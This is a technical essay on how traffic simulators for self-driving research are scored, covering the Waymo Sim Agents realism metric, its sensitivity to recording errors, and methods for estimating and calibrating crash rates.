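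The score also depends on chance, since another 32 rollouts would give slightly different histograms. Ahmadi and colleagues show that the variance shrinks as the number of rollouts grows, but more slowly when the simulator fits the log badly. They divide the number of rollouts by a mismatch factor:

κ = Σₖ αₖ² / qₖ

Here αₖ is the share of recorded values in bin k and qₖ is the share of simulated values. For the speeds above, κ is about 1.17, so the 32 rollouts are equivalent to about 27 from a perfect simulator. The derivation treats the time steps as independent, which Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A car's speed hardly changes in a tenth of a second, so the uncertainty for a single car is probably larger than the formula gives. Averaging over tens of thousands of scenes greatly reduces this uncertainty, but an evaluator with only a few hundred scenes should repeat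 the rollouts to see how much the score changes.

### Why simpler measures were not enough

The average distance from the recorded trajectory, or average displacement error (ADE), penalises reasonable alternatives. Ahmadi and colleagues add that it is a poor guide once a rollout has departed from the log. If a simulated car has got into a dangerous situation, a human driver would deal with the danger, and swerving back towards the recorded path could make it worse.

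In the 2023 results, the two kinds of measure ranked the winning entry and MTR+++ in opposite orders. The winner had a higher realism score, 0.645 against 0.608, but a worse ADE, 3.9 metres against 2.1. A common remedy is minADE, which counts only the rollout closest to the log. Montali and colleagues found that entries with a lower minADE tended to have higher realism scores. However, a simulator could produce one good rollout and 31 absurd ones without any penalty under minADE.

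A raw collision rate does not compare simulated driving with human driving, and parked cars would keep it at zero. It is still worth reporting beside a realism score, since one can improve while the other gets worse. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested CAT-K, a published simulator, with and without rules that steered it away from crashes and violations. The rules cut its collision rate from 4.7% to 4.2% and lowered its realism score from 0.7647 to 0.7611. Whether collisions should be removed from a simulator is disputed, but the realism score alone would not show that they had become rarer.

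Studies define the collision rate differently. Rahmani and colleagues describe a scene-level rate that counts collisions between any two simulated road users, excluding the vehicle under test. Wang and colleagues count every moving road user in the scene, because WOSAC's own figures cover only the road users it scores and would miss collisions among the others.

Other researchers had compared simulated and recorded traffic over a whole dataset. Symphony, an earlier simulator, used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far two histograms lie from their average. BITS, another earlier simulator, used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one histogram would have to move, and how far, to match the other. Montali and colleagues report that such dataset-level distances had limited sensitivity in their experiments.

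For example, a log might contain a hundred cars standing at red lights and a hundred driving at 15 metres per second on open roads. A simulator that sends the first hundred through the red lights at that speed and stops the others on the open road would produce exactly the same overall histogram of speeds, so both distances would be zero. WOSAC would give every one of these cars a speed likelihood close to zero, because it compares each car with its own recording in its own scene.

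Researchers still use dataset-level distances. Wang and colleagues calculate Jensen–Shannon distances for speed, angular speed and the distance to the nearest road user. On nuPlan, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues use a Wasserstein distance based on acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), where lower values are better. They report a distance of 0.318 and a collision rate of 27.2% for a simulator called Nexus, compared with 0.472 and 23.8% for one called GUMP. Nexus therefore accelerates and brakes more like people do but crashes more often, which a distance based on acceleration and jerk cannot detect.

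One advantage of dataset-level comparison is that it pools many scenes, which evaluators must do to estimate how often drivers crash. WOSAC has a single recording of each scene, and evaluators cannot tell from one recording whether one driver in fifty or one in five thousand would have crashed there.

### The 2023 results

Ten teams entered the first competition, from March to May 2023. Montali and colleagues compared the entries with several baselines, including one in which cars kept their initial speed and heading, and a logged oracle that copied the secret recordings 32 times.

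| Entry | Speed | Time to collision | Collision | Leaving the road | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.002 | 0.734 | 0.000 | 0.287 | 0.155 |
| Constant velocity | 0.074 | 0.737 | 0.345 | 0.455 | 0.287 |
| MTR+++ | 0.414 | 0.797 | 0.861 | 0.895 | 0.608 |
| MVTE (winner) | 0.445 | 0.832 | 0.893 | 0.908 | 0.645 |
| Logged oracle | 0.561 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.722 |

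Montali and colleagues treat 0.722 as the practical upper limit for that version. The winner nearly matched the oracle on angular acceleration (0.481 against 0.489) but scored far below it on collisions and on the distance road users keep from one another.

Good simulators score only slightly better than useless ones on time to collision. Even random movement scores 0.734, perhaps because randomly placed cars rarely line up behind one another and most recorded cars are not about to hit the car ahead. This is a problem when people read the overall realism score as evidence about safety, because time to collision is the feature closest to the near-crash measures safety researchers use.

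Varying the rollouts raised scores. One of Waymo's baselines used Wayformer, a model that predicts several possible paths for each road user. It scored 0.338 when it repeated the most likely path in all 32 rollouts and 0.421 when it sampled among the possible paths. The winning team added variety by training three versions of its model and choosing one at random for each rollout.

Reacting more often did not always improve the score. The Wayformer baseline with identical rollouts scored 0.575 when it updated its plan twice a second, but only 0.338 when it did so ten times a second. Its developers had trained it only on recordings, so its errors built up from one plan to the next. The easiest way to raise the score of such a model was therefore to make it respond less often to the surrounding traffic, even though simulated drivers are supposed to react. The winner was the only entry trained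 in a closed loop.

Montali and colleagues state that this version counted collisions and road departures twice as much as the other features. Those weights would give the winner a total of 0.651 and the oracle 0.729, slightly more than the published 0.645 and 0.722, so the actual weights must have been somewhat different. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* still described the double weighting in February 2026, although the 2025 version counts a collision five times as much as speed.

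### Changes to the metric

Waymo has revised the calculation several times:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| V0, 2023 | Original nine features, used for the competition's final ranking |
| V1, December 2023 | More accurate detection of collisions and road departures |
| March 2024 | Smoother speeds and accelerations, rounded vehicle shapes, corrections at overpasses, new histogram bins |
| 2025 | New red-light feature, time to collision for vehicles only |

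Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* keeps the original leaderboard, while the 2023 scores above come from V1. The rounded shapes of 2024 matter because a rectangular box has corners that most cars lack, so two cars that pass very close to each other could collide in one version and not in the next, even if both drove exactly the same way.

Such revisions can change scores more than years of progress do. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) tested SUMO, a long-established traffic simulator that moves cars by fixed rules with fewer than a hundred adjustable parameters. SUMO scored 0.653 on the 2024 version, higher than the 0.645 of the 2023 winner, a learned model. The two scores were calculated differently, so the higher one is not evidence that SUMO is better.

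The scores for each group of features have also changed meaning. *The 2nd Place Solution for 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) reports a trial with kinematic, interactive and map scores of 0.0934, 0.1243 and 0.0659, which add up to its total of 0.2836. Each group score is now a weighted average within the group, so leading simulators have interactive scores of about 0.81, which cannot be compared with the 0.1243 from 2023.

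Ahmadi and colleagues rescored older models with the 2025 weights and set the missing red-light feature to 1, which assumes that nobody ran a red light. Good models score about 0.98 on that feature, so this adds roughly 0.001 to a model's total score. The gap between first and fifth place on the current leaderboard can be that small.

### Where scores stand in 2026

Waymo is not holding a formal competition in 2026, according to its *Challenges*, but researchers can still submit to the leaderboard. The best published scores on the 2025 version are about 0.786. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report 0.7865 for AutoWorld, which uses laser scans of the scene as well as recorded trajectories. They also list DecompGAIL at 0.7864, SMART-R1 at 0.7858, CAT-K at 0.7846 and SMART at 0.7814. SMART builds each trajectory from a vocabulary of short movements, much as a language model builds a sentence from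 words. CAT-K and SMART-R1 are versions of SMART with further training.

The logged oracle's 0.722 from 2023 comes from the older version, so it can't be compared with these higher figures, and they don't show that simulators are now more human-like than recorded human driving. On any given version and set of scenes, the oracle remains the practical reference for a high score.

The leading models' scores differ only slightly, and collisions are not the main reason for the differences. SMART-R1 scores 0.0044 higher than SMART. Based on the feature likelihoods and weights that Pei and colleagues publish, the kinematic features contribute 0.0018 of this, leaving the road less often contributes 0.0013, and collisions contribute only 0.0004. Pei and colleagues trained SMART-R1 with the realism score itself as the reward. Ahmadi and colleagues did much the same, crediting each rollout according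 to how much the score would fall without it. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect what the formula rewards more than any general gain in realism.

Simulators built for other purposes tend to score lower. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports a score of 0.7145 for a model that lets users make individual drivers faster or more cautious. Cornelisse and colleagues report 0.68 for self-play without human data. An engineer who needs an aggressive driver on demand may reasonably prefer the controllable model to one that scores 0.07 higher.

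Scores also depend on which scenes are used. SMART-R1 scores 0.7858 on the full test set but 0.7746 on the 2% of validation scenes that Pei and colleagues used for their smaller experiments. That difference is more than twice the gap between SMART and AutoWorld. CAT-K likewise scores 0.7846 on the leaderboard but 0.7647 when Wang and colleagues ran it in their own setup. A developer who tests a simulator on a convenient sample and compares the result with the leaderboard could easily mistake such a difference for a real difference between simulators.

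The remedy is to run the logged oracle (copies of the recorded driving) and a crude baseline through the same code on the same scenes. Cornelisse did this on scenes without recorded collisions or road departures. The oracle scored 0.820 and a random policy scored 0.454, so a simulator that scored 0.60 would be closer to the random policy's score than to the oracle's. In the 2023 results, the oracle scored 0.722 and random movement scored 0.155, and a score of 0.60 would have been close to that of the winning entry.

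## Checking what a realism score rewards

Scoring a logged oracle and a random policy shows how high and how low a realism score can go on a given set of scenes, but not what raises or lowers a simulator's score between those limits. An evaluator can find out by changing one thing about the recorded trajectories and rescoring them. If worse driving leaves the score unchanged, or better driving lowers it, the score does not measure what its users think it does.

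### The audit

The audit needs four entries:

- the logged oracle
- a random policy
- the oracle with a known number of faults, such as collisions, added to it
- the oracle with its errors removed, meaning the same trajectories without the collisions and road departures that appear in the recordings

The evaluator should write down the expected ranking before seeing any scores. The oracle should rank first and the random policy last, and worse faults should lower the score more than milder ones. The error-free copy's expected rank depends on what the errors are. If two cars overlap in a recording only because the sensors misplaced one of them, deleting the overlap should not lower the score. If the cars really crashed, deleting the crash makes the simulated traffic a little less realistic, so the score should drop slightly.

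Cornelisse ran these tests on WOSAC, using a version of its score built into the driving simulator PufferDrive. Her clean scenes contain no recorded collisions or road departures.

| Entry | Scenes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Logged oracle | Clean | 0.820 |
| Oracle with one collision in every rollout | Clean | 0.57 |
| Random policy | Clean | 0.454 |
| Logged oracle | Unfiltered | 0.82 |
| Oracle with errors removed | Unfiltered | 0.72 |

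Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) give the figure for the oracle on unfiltered scenes in *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation*. They cite the audit to explain why they judge their own simulator mainly by another measure.

On clean scenes the policies rank in a sensible order, but the random policy gets more than half the oracle's score while straying about 27 metres from the recorded path on average. Emerge Lab's documentation for PufferDrive breaks down a similar pair of scores, from 229 clean scenes, by feature group. The random policy scores 0.214 on the kinematic features, against the oracle's 0.606, and 0.657 on the interactive features, against 0.846. Driving at random therefore reduces the score least, in proportion, on the interactive features, which describe encounters with other road users and are the ones a safety evaluator would look at first.

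### Adding collisions

Cornelisse added collisions to the oracle by changing only the yes-or-no marker that records them, without moving the cars. One collision in each of the 32 rollouts cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57. Before the change, all 32 rollouts matched the log in having no collision, so the collision likelihood, with its small correction for empty bins, was 32.1/32.2, or 0.997. Afterwards none of them matched, and it was 0.1/32.2, or 0.003. The collision feature has a weight of 0.25 in the score, so this change explains the whole drop.

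She then put many collisions into a single rollout, and the total score fell by only 0.008, because the other 31 rollouts still matched the log and the likelihood was 31.1/32.2, or 0.966. The drop is the same whether the car collides at one time step or at all of them. Thirty-two collisions lower the score about 32 times as much when they are spread over 32 rollouts as when they all occur in one.

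Cornelisse considers this a flaw, because a car that collides once is very different from one that collides ten times. Counting rollouts is defensible, though, when the aim is to estimate how often drivers crash. Simulated boxes can pass through each other, so a single crash may last for twenty time steps, and an evaluator should count it once. The more serious omission is severity, since a bumper touched at walking pace and a head-on crash at 40 mph receive the same marker. Waymo's related *Scenario Generation* challenge counts collisions at each time step, which penalizes a long overlap more than a short one but still does not measure the speed of impact.

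Two such markers, one for collisions and one for leaving the road, make up half of the total weight. On clean scenes they contribute about 0.50 of the oracle's score of 0.82. Montali and colleagues gave these features extra weight to promote safety, which is an odd reason in a measure of realism. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* gives a better reason, which is that human drivers almost never collide or leave the road, so a simulated driver who does is clearly unrealistic. That defence holds only if human drivers almost never do either in the recordings.

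### Errors in the recordings

Cornelisse checked 5,000 randomly chosen scenes from Waymo's training data. A collision appeared in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and an off-road event in 16.3%. If the collisions were real, these drivers would crash about once every three and a half minutes. She concludes that nearly all the collisions are labelling errors. Her count covers only the road users Waymo selects for prediction, whose tracks are less noisy than the rest, so the error rates in the full data would be higher.

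The off-road events are harder to classify. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, explain that some maps omit car parks, so a driver who turns into one wrongly appears to leave the road. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, show a recorded car turning into a car park while their simulated car carries straight on. The simulated car gets a low map score even though it never leaves the road. Chang and colleagues object that going straight on was also a valid choice. They are right about a single scene, but if many drivers turn in at that point, a simulator in which nobody does so fails to reproduce a common choice. The score should then show a difference in route choice rather than a difference in staying on the road.

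Based on a manual review of the validation scenes, *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* also independently estimates that noise in the log penalises the safer policy in about 6% of scenes. This is compatible with Cornelisse's higher numbers, since she counted apparent events in single trajectories, while the 6% refers to scenes where the noise distorted the evaluation.

In one of their scenes, observation noise makes a human-driven vehicle appear to hit the edge of the road. They scored a simulator before and after further training that made it safer:

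| Version | Off-road rate | Off-road likelihood | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6.7% | 0.771 | 0.700 |
| After | 0.5% | 0.176 | 0.550 |

The safer version scored 0.595 lower on off-road likelihood. At a weight of 0.25, that lowers its realism score by 0.149, which is almost exactly the difference between the two realism scores.

### A perfect copy without the errors

On unfiltered scenes, Cornelisse compared the oracle with a copy identical except that she set every collision and off-road marker to "no". She calls this policy superhuman, because it drives exactly as the recorded people did but never makes a mistake. It scored only 0.72. Wherever a recording contains a false road departure, the plain oracle repeats it in all 32 rollouts and gets a likelihood of 0.997, while the error-free copy never does and gets 0.003. For each false marker, the error-free copy therefore loses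 about a quarter of the points available for that road user.

The error rates in her sample account for only half of the gap. They total 20.5% of trajectories, and 20.5% of 0.25 is about 0.05, but the reported difference is 0.10. The rest may come from how the code combines the road users in a scene. If one of four has a false off-road marker, an ordinary average gives an off-road likelihood of 0.75 and a geometric mean gives 0.24. The scene in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* suggests that the code uses a geometric mean. The likelihood there fell to 0.176, but the simulator controls two to eight road users per scene, so with one false marker an ordinary average would have stayed near 0.5 or above. If her scoring run included more road users than her count of errors did, noisier tracks could also have widened the gap.

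Cornelisse notes that 0.72 would have ranked 35th of 36 on the current leaderboard. That rank is a rough guide at best, because the leaderboard entries ran on different scenes. The drop from 0.82 to 0.72 is firmer evidence, and if the recorded errors are false, the score ranks the two entries in the wrong order.

She also suspects that, beyond some point, developers who raise their scores are only fitting the noise. This is plausible, especially since Ahmadi and colleagues, among others, now train simulators on the score itself, but she has not shown that it explains the current rankings. In Emerge Lab's results on clean scenes, where there are no false events to fit, a version of the imitation-trained simulator SMART still beats self-play by 0.805 to 0.737. Most of that gap comes from the kinematic features, on which SMART scores 0.534 and self-play 0.319, because agents trained by self-play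 without human data do accelerate and brake differently from people.

### Whether simulated traffic should crash

Several teams in the 2023 competition designed their simulators to avoid collisions. MTR+++ searched for combinations of paths in which nobody collided, and Collision Avoidance Detour generated a new future whenever it predicted a crash. Montali and colleagues concede that people prefer traffic without crashes, but they describe this approach as "trimming the tail of the distribution". Real traffic includes distracted drivers, and a poor planner should crash into some of them in simulation.

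They also warn that deleting crashes after the fact is dangerous because the vehicle under test may have caused them. Suppose a planner turns across oncoming traffic and is hit in 5 of 32 rollouts. If the simulator replaces those five with collision-free ones, the dangerous planner will appear to have had no collisions.

The critics want to score safety separately from realism. Cornelisse would make avoiding collisions and road departures a hard constraint for ordinary driving, and measure similarity to human driving only among behaviour that meets it. Chang and colleagues argue that driving that resembles logged behaviour is not necessarily safe, or even human-like.

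Waymo presents the WOSAC task as matching the distribution of real traffic, and nobody offered it as a way to judge a vehicle for deployment. Cornelisse accepts this in a footnote. It weakens her most striking result, since a low score for a superhuman driver does not show that the driver is unfit for the road. But she adds that simulated road users are engineering tools, and that their faults are harder to find when one number mixes ordinary driving with failures.

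Much of this dispute is about real crashes, but the audit's evidence concerns false crashes that come from labelling errors. Neither side has a reason to keep those errors, since simulated traffic should include distracted drivers but not sensor errors. Montali and colleagues have the better argument about real crashes, at least for traffic, but their formula does not reliably reward what they argue for.

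Suppose that one driver in a hundred crashes in a certain kind of scene, that nothing in the opening second reveals which one, and that each scene has one scored road user. Leaving aside the small correction for empty bins, the average collision likelihood is:

- 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.980 for a simulator that crashes in 1% of its rollouts
- 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.990 for a simulator that never crashes

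The simulator that never crashes scores highest because WOSAC converts the logarithms back into probabilities before it averages over scenes. Averaging the logarithms would give the top score to the simulator with the human crash rate. If the code takes a geometric mean over the road users in each scene, the effect is weaker but still present. With four road users, the best-scoring crash rate would be about 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate.

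A simulator can predict some false collisions. Li and colleagues describe recordings in which two cars already overlap when the simulation begins. A simulator trained on many such scenes can learn to continue the overlap, which raises its score. An entrant can therefore lower its score by leaving out these false collisions, even though it can raise its score by leaving out real crashes that nobody could foresee.

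Reducing collisions often raises the score, because learned simulators collide far more than the people in the log. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* started from a simulator with a realism score of 0.724, a collision rate of 12.4% and an off-road rate of 15.3%. Generating extra rollouts and keeping the safest ones lowered the off-road rate to 5.2% and raised the score to 0.758. Two kinds of reinforcement learning cut collisions to 8.7% and 7.5% but lowered the score to 0.694 and 0.703. They also made the rollouts much less varied, which WOSAC rightly penalises. A third kind, which kept the simulator closer to its original behaviour, cut collisions to 9.3% and raised the score slightly, to 0.728. If the realism score falls after safety training, the evaluator therefore has to check whether behaviour also became less varied before concluding that the metric penalised safety.

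### Repairs

The most useful change is to report safety separately from realism. Cornelisse and colleagues report a realism score of 0.755 for SMART and 0.725 for self-play with a little human data, although SMART collides more often and reaches its destination less often. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang and colleagues report rates of collisions, road departures and traffic-rule violations alongside the realism score. For simulated traffic, separate reporting is better than a hard safety constraint, which would remove distracted drivers along with software faults.

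Li and colleagues go further and use the share of valid scenes as their main measure. A scene is valid only if nobody collides, nobody leaves the road and everyone's motion is physically possible. Their method raised that share from 32% to 72% on the nuPlan dataset. The measure is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how many road users are in each scene. If each road user has a 2% chance of a fault, independently of the others, 90% of scenes with five road users are valid but only 67% of scenes with twenty. A scene full of parked cars also counts as valid, so they separately compare speeds and distances with recorded ones.

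Separate reporting does not correct the recordings. For their WOSAC test, Li and colleagues screened the reference trajectories for collisions and off-road events, and kept 400 scenes with plenty of movement. Screening removes false events, but it can also remove real crashes and every scene in which someone turns into an unmapped car park. An option that discards less data is to ignore only the affected marker for the affected road user. The changes Waymo lists for the 2025 version do not address false events in the recordings.

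Cornelisse also wants features that account for time. Currently, a driver who accelerates hard at the start of a scene can score the same as one who does so at the end, even though only one of them may have pulled out in front of someone. Scoring each step separately would require exact timing and leave only 32 values for a 20-bin histogram. Two-second windows would be a reasonable compromise because they would give each histogram 640 values and allow for a driver who brakes slightly early or late.

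Smoothing the histograms would also remove abrupt jumps in probability between bins. In the worked example of a car on a city street, a recorded speed of 8.74 metres per second falls in a bin with a probability of 0.50, while a speed of 8.76 falls in one with 0.15, although nobody could see the difference on the road. A kernel density estimate would smooth the histogram by spreading each simulated value over nearby values, but the evaluator must choose how far to spread them. Too much smoothing of the distance to the nearest road user would make it hard to distinguish a near miss from a collision.

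Finally, Cornelisse suggests dividing each score by the oracle's score on the same scenes. On Emerge Lab's clean scenes this would give SMART 0.97 and self-play 0.89, but the random policy would still get 0.58. Subtracting the random policy's score as well gives a more readable scale:

normalised score = (simulator − random) / (oracle − random)

SMART then scores 0.92, self-play 0.73 and the random policy 0. The evaluator should calculate these scores on clean scenes. On unfiltered scenes, part of the oracle's score comes from reproducing recording errors, so a simulator could move closer to 1 by reproducing them too.

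## Matching how often crashes and near-crashes happen

Even on scenes without false events, a simulator can score nearly as well as the oracle while its crash rate is off by a factor of a hundred, because recordings contain almost no crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles for human drivers, taken from Michigan records for 2016 to 2021. A car travelling at 25 mph covers a sixteenth of a mile in a nine-second scene, so at that rate it would crash in about one scene in 5.3 million. If each of the 44,920 scenes in WOSAC's test set followed one such car, the chance that any of them contained a real crash would be under 1%.

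Events this rare barely affect an average likelihood. If the true probability of a crash is p and a simulator uses q, its average log-likelihood falls short of the best possible value by:

loss = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

A simulator in which crashes are a hundred times too rare loses 0.0000007 in log-likelihood per scene. In the earlier example, where 30% of drivers turned into a gap, a simulator that turned 29% of the time would lose 0.00024, over 300 times as much. A developer who tunes a simulator by likelihood therefore gains far more from a small correction to ordinary driving than from correcting the crash rate.

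Learned simulators usually produce too many crashes, though some models produce too few. AutoWorld has one of the highest realism scores on WOSAC, yet Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report that it has a collision rate of 8.14% on nuPlan, compared with 23.91% for the next best simulator in their comparison.

Driver models with random variation added can crash too rarely. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained a network to predict a vehicle's next acceleration and the standard deviation around it, then measured how far real accelerations fell from the prediction. Under a normal distribution, one deviation in 1.7 million would exceed five standard deviations. The real distributions had much heavier tails, and the researchers describe the share δ of deviations larger than σ standard deviations as:

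δ = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k)

For acceleration and braking at one German motorway site, a is 2.21 and k is −0.223, so about one deviation in 200 exceeds five standard deviations. Across all the datasets, the normal distribution understated the frequency of such deviations by a factor of about 71,000 on average. Simulated drivers with normally distributed deviations had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, although a real rate of about 2 per million miles implies some 70. With the heavier tail, the simulated rate was 3.1 per million miles, about 50% above the real rate, but the researchers had not adjusted the model to any crash records.

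### The crash rate as an average over traffic

A naturalistic driving environment is simulated traffic in which road users do things as often as real ones do, including dangerous things. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, define a driving system's crash rate as an expectation over that traffic:

μ = E[P(crash | x)] = Σₓ P(x) · P(crash | x)

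Here x is one complete episode, meaning the starting positions and everything the other road users then do. P(x) is the probability of that episode in natural traffic, and P(crash | x) is the chance that the driving system crashes in it. If every episode is one mile long, μ is the crash rate per mile.

Suppose another driver runs a red light across the vehicle's path once every 10,000 miles on average, the vehicle hits that driver 3% of the time, and it never crashes otherwise. Its crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.03 per mile, or 3 per million miles. In a simulator where nobody runs red lights, the same vehicle would have a crash rate of zero.

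The Monte Carlo estimator is simply the share of n simulated miles that end in a crash:

μ̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ Iᵢ

Iᵢ is 1 if mile i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Over n miles, the estimated crash rate has a relative standard error of √[(1 − μ)/(nμ)], where μ is the probability of a crash per mile. This is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of crashes, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 crashes. At 3 crashes per million miles, that requires 33 million miles, or about 150 years of non-stop driving at 25 mph. A 95% confidence interval of ±10% requires about 384 crashes and 128 million miles. A vehicle that crashes a thousand times as often needs only a thousandth of the distance, so showing that a vehicle is dangerous is much quicker than showing that it is as safe as people.

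Importance sampling reduces the distance by making dangerous episodes more common and then correcting for the change. The evaluator draws episodes from an altered distribution q and gives each crash a weight:

μ̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ [P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · Iᵢ

In the red-light example, suppose the simulator puts a red-light runner in every second mile. The natural frequency is one in 10,000 miles, so each crash counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002 of a crash. The vehicle now crashes in 1.5% of miles, and a standard error of 10% takes about 6,600 miles, about 5,000 times fewer than at the natural frequency. This is within the range reported in *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), whose simulator estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

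In a real street scene, the evaluator must also choose which behaviour to make more common. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, published in 2021, established the approach that Liu and colleagues follow. At each moment, the simulator takes each manoeuvre another road user could make and multiplies its probability by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash. It adds up the results for each road user, makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the one with the highest total, and leaves everyone else's behaviour natural.

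The estimated chance of a crash comes from a surrogate, a model that stands in for the vehicle under test. Liu and colleagues use a model of human driving as the surrogate, so their test is most efficient for a vehicle that has difficulty in the same situations as people. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) warn in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that such tests can underestimate the crash rate if the vehicle has weaknesses that the surrogate lacks.

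Suppose the vehicle in the example has a second weakness. In one mile in 100,000, a car reverses out of a driveway, and the vehicle hits it 30% of the time. The true crash rate is now 6 per million miles. If the surrogate handles reversing cars perfectly, the simulator won't make them more common, and about 99 in 100 tests of 6,600 miles will contain no such crash. Those tests will give an estimate of around 3 per million, half the true rate. The remaining test will give about 300 per million, because a crash in an unaltered mile has a weight of 2. The estimator is unbiased, but a single test will give an estimate far from the true rate. Yang and colleagues reduce this risk by combining several surrogates and adjusting the mixture as results come in.

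### NeuralNDE

A naturalistic driving environment is only useful for this purpose if its crash rate matches the real one. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced NeuralNDE, the first learned simulator to have its crashes checked against real ones. It reproduces a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors recorded every vehicle's position and heading 2.5 times a second.

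A neural network predicts the vehicles' next movements together, and the simulator draws from those predictions. With this network alone, the simulated vehicles crash far too often, because the network learned almost entirely from ordinary driving. To correct this, Yan and colleagues added two components. If the next step contains a collision, a "conflict critic" allows it with a certain probability. If the critic doesn't allow it, a second network changes the vehicles' movements to keep them apart. This second network learned from examples generated by a simple physical rule that makes vehicles on a collision course repel each other. It reduces the error in the crash rate by several orders of magnitude.

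About 15,000 hours of simulation produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The mix of crash types and their severity also resembled police records from 2016 to 2020. For near-crashes, the distributions of post-encroachment times and of distances between vehicles less than 10 metres apart were both close to the real ones.

Severity and near-crashes are better tests of the simulator than crash rate and crash types, because Yan and colleagues adjusted the acceptance probability to match the last two. They ran the simulator, multiplied the probability by the real crash rate divided by the simulated rate, and repeated this until the two rates agreed. They then adjusted the probability separately for each crash type to match the real mix. The agreement on crash rate and crash types therefore shows only that the adjustment worked. Chen and colleagues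 object that the acceptance step changes the model's own crash rate by several orders of magnitude.

The difference between 1.25 and 1.21 also means little. The standard error of a crash count is roughly its square root, so a real rate based on fewer than about 900 crashes has a standard error larger than that 3% difference.

The acceptance probabilities produce the right number of crashes for the rate at which simulated people get into conflicts. They may need to change when a developer adds a driving system that gets into different conflicts or leaves them differently. If the repelling rule also moves other cars out of the automated vehicle's way, it could prevent crashes that the vehicle's own mistakes would have caused. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently around automated vehicles and that the model may need to account for this.

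Matching near-crashes could reduce the dependence on crash records, because near-crashes are much more common. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *Simulating the Unseen* that SHRP2, the American study of everyday driving, captured only one to two thousand crashes, most of them minor, over millions of miles. They also note that countless encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely. Near-crash counts can therefore rank situations by danger without giving a reliable crash rate. The traffic model also matters. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) explains that engineers developed the standard car-following and lane-changing models to reproduce traffic flow, and that the models have limited realism in conflicts. A simulator can have the right number of near-crashes but the wrong number of crashes if its drivers escape more or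 less often than real drivers do.

### Adding human errors

The two papers that Liu and colleagues published in October 2026 start with the mistakes that cause crashes. They use a classification from a US crash survey, which attributes 41% of crashes to recognition errors such as not noticing another car, 33% to decision errors such as misjudging a gap, 11% to poor vehicle control and 7% to sleep and related causes.

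In the simulator, each driver has a small probability at every time step of ignoring one of the six nearest road users for a while. Ignoring a car just ahead may cause a rear-end crash, and ignoring one that has priority at a roundabout may cause a crash from the side. In *TeraSim*, Sun and colleagues describe such errors in general by a triggering condition, a resulting behaviour and a probability. For example, the condition may be that a car less than 20 metres ahead is travelling at least 5 metres per second more slowly.

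Making a simulated driver ignore a neighbouring car represents recognition errors well but decision errors less well. A driver who misjudges a gap has seen the other car and may still brake when the mistake becomes obvious, but the simulated driver does not respond until the period of inattention ends. Two simulators could therefore produce the same number of crashes but give the vehicle under test quite different chances of avoiding a crash once another driver has made an error.

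To match real crash types, Liu and colleagues use a matrix A. Its entry Aₖᵢ is the number of crashes of type k that error i contributes at its current probability. They multiply the probability of each error by a factor Iᵢ and assume that crashes rise in proportion:

R̂ₖ = Σᵢ Aₖᵢ · Iᵢ

They then choose the factors, each between 0.5 and 2, that minimise the total absolute difference between the predicted rates R̂ₖ and the real rates Rₖ. They expect proportionality to hold only for small changes, so they rerun the simulation with the new probabilities and repeat the calculation.

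### If distraction is understated by half

An invented example shows how much the assumption matters. In it, simulated drivers are distracted half as often as real drivers but misjudge gaps equally often. The rates below are in crashes per million miles. An angle crash is one in which the vehicles' paths cross.

| Crash type | From distraction | From misjudged gaps | Simulated total | Real rate |
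|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Angle | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The factors have to satisfy 0.8·I₁ + 0.1·I₂ = 1.7 and 0.2·I₁ + 0.9·I₂ = 1.3. The solution is I₁ = 2 and I₂ = 1, which correctly doubles distraction and leaves misjudged gaps unchanged.

Suppose that angle crashes from distraction happen only when both drivers are distracted, because one attentive driver would brake in time. Halving each driver's distraction then cuts these crashes to a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.1 per million miles. With 0.1 in place of 0.2 in the table, the calculation gives factors of 1.97 for distraction and 1.23 for misjudged gaps, because it wrongly assigns some of the missing angle crashes to misjudged gaps. When the evaluator runs the simulation with these factors, angle crashes occur at a rate of 1.49, about 15% too often. A second round corrects the overall factors to 2.00 and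 1.01, even though proportionality does not hold in this case.

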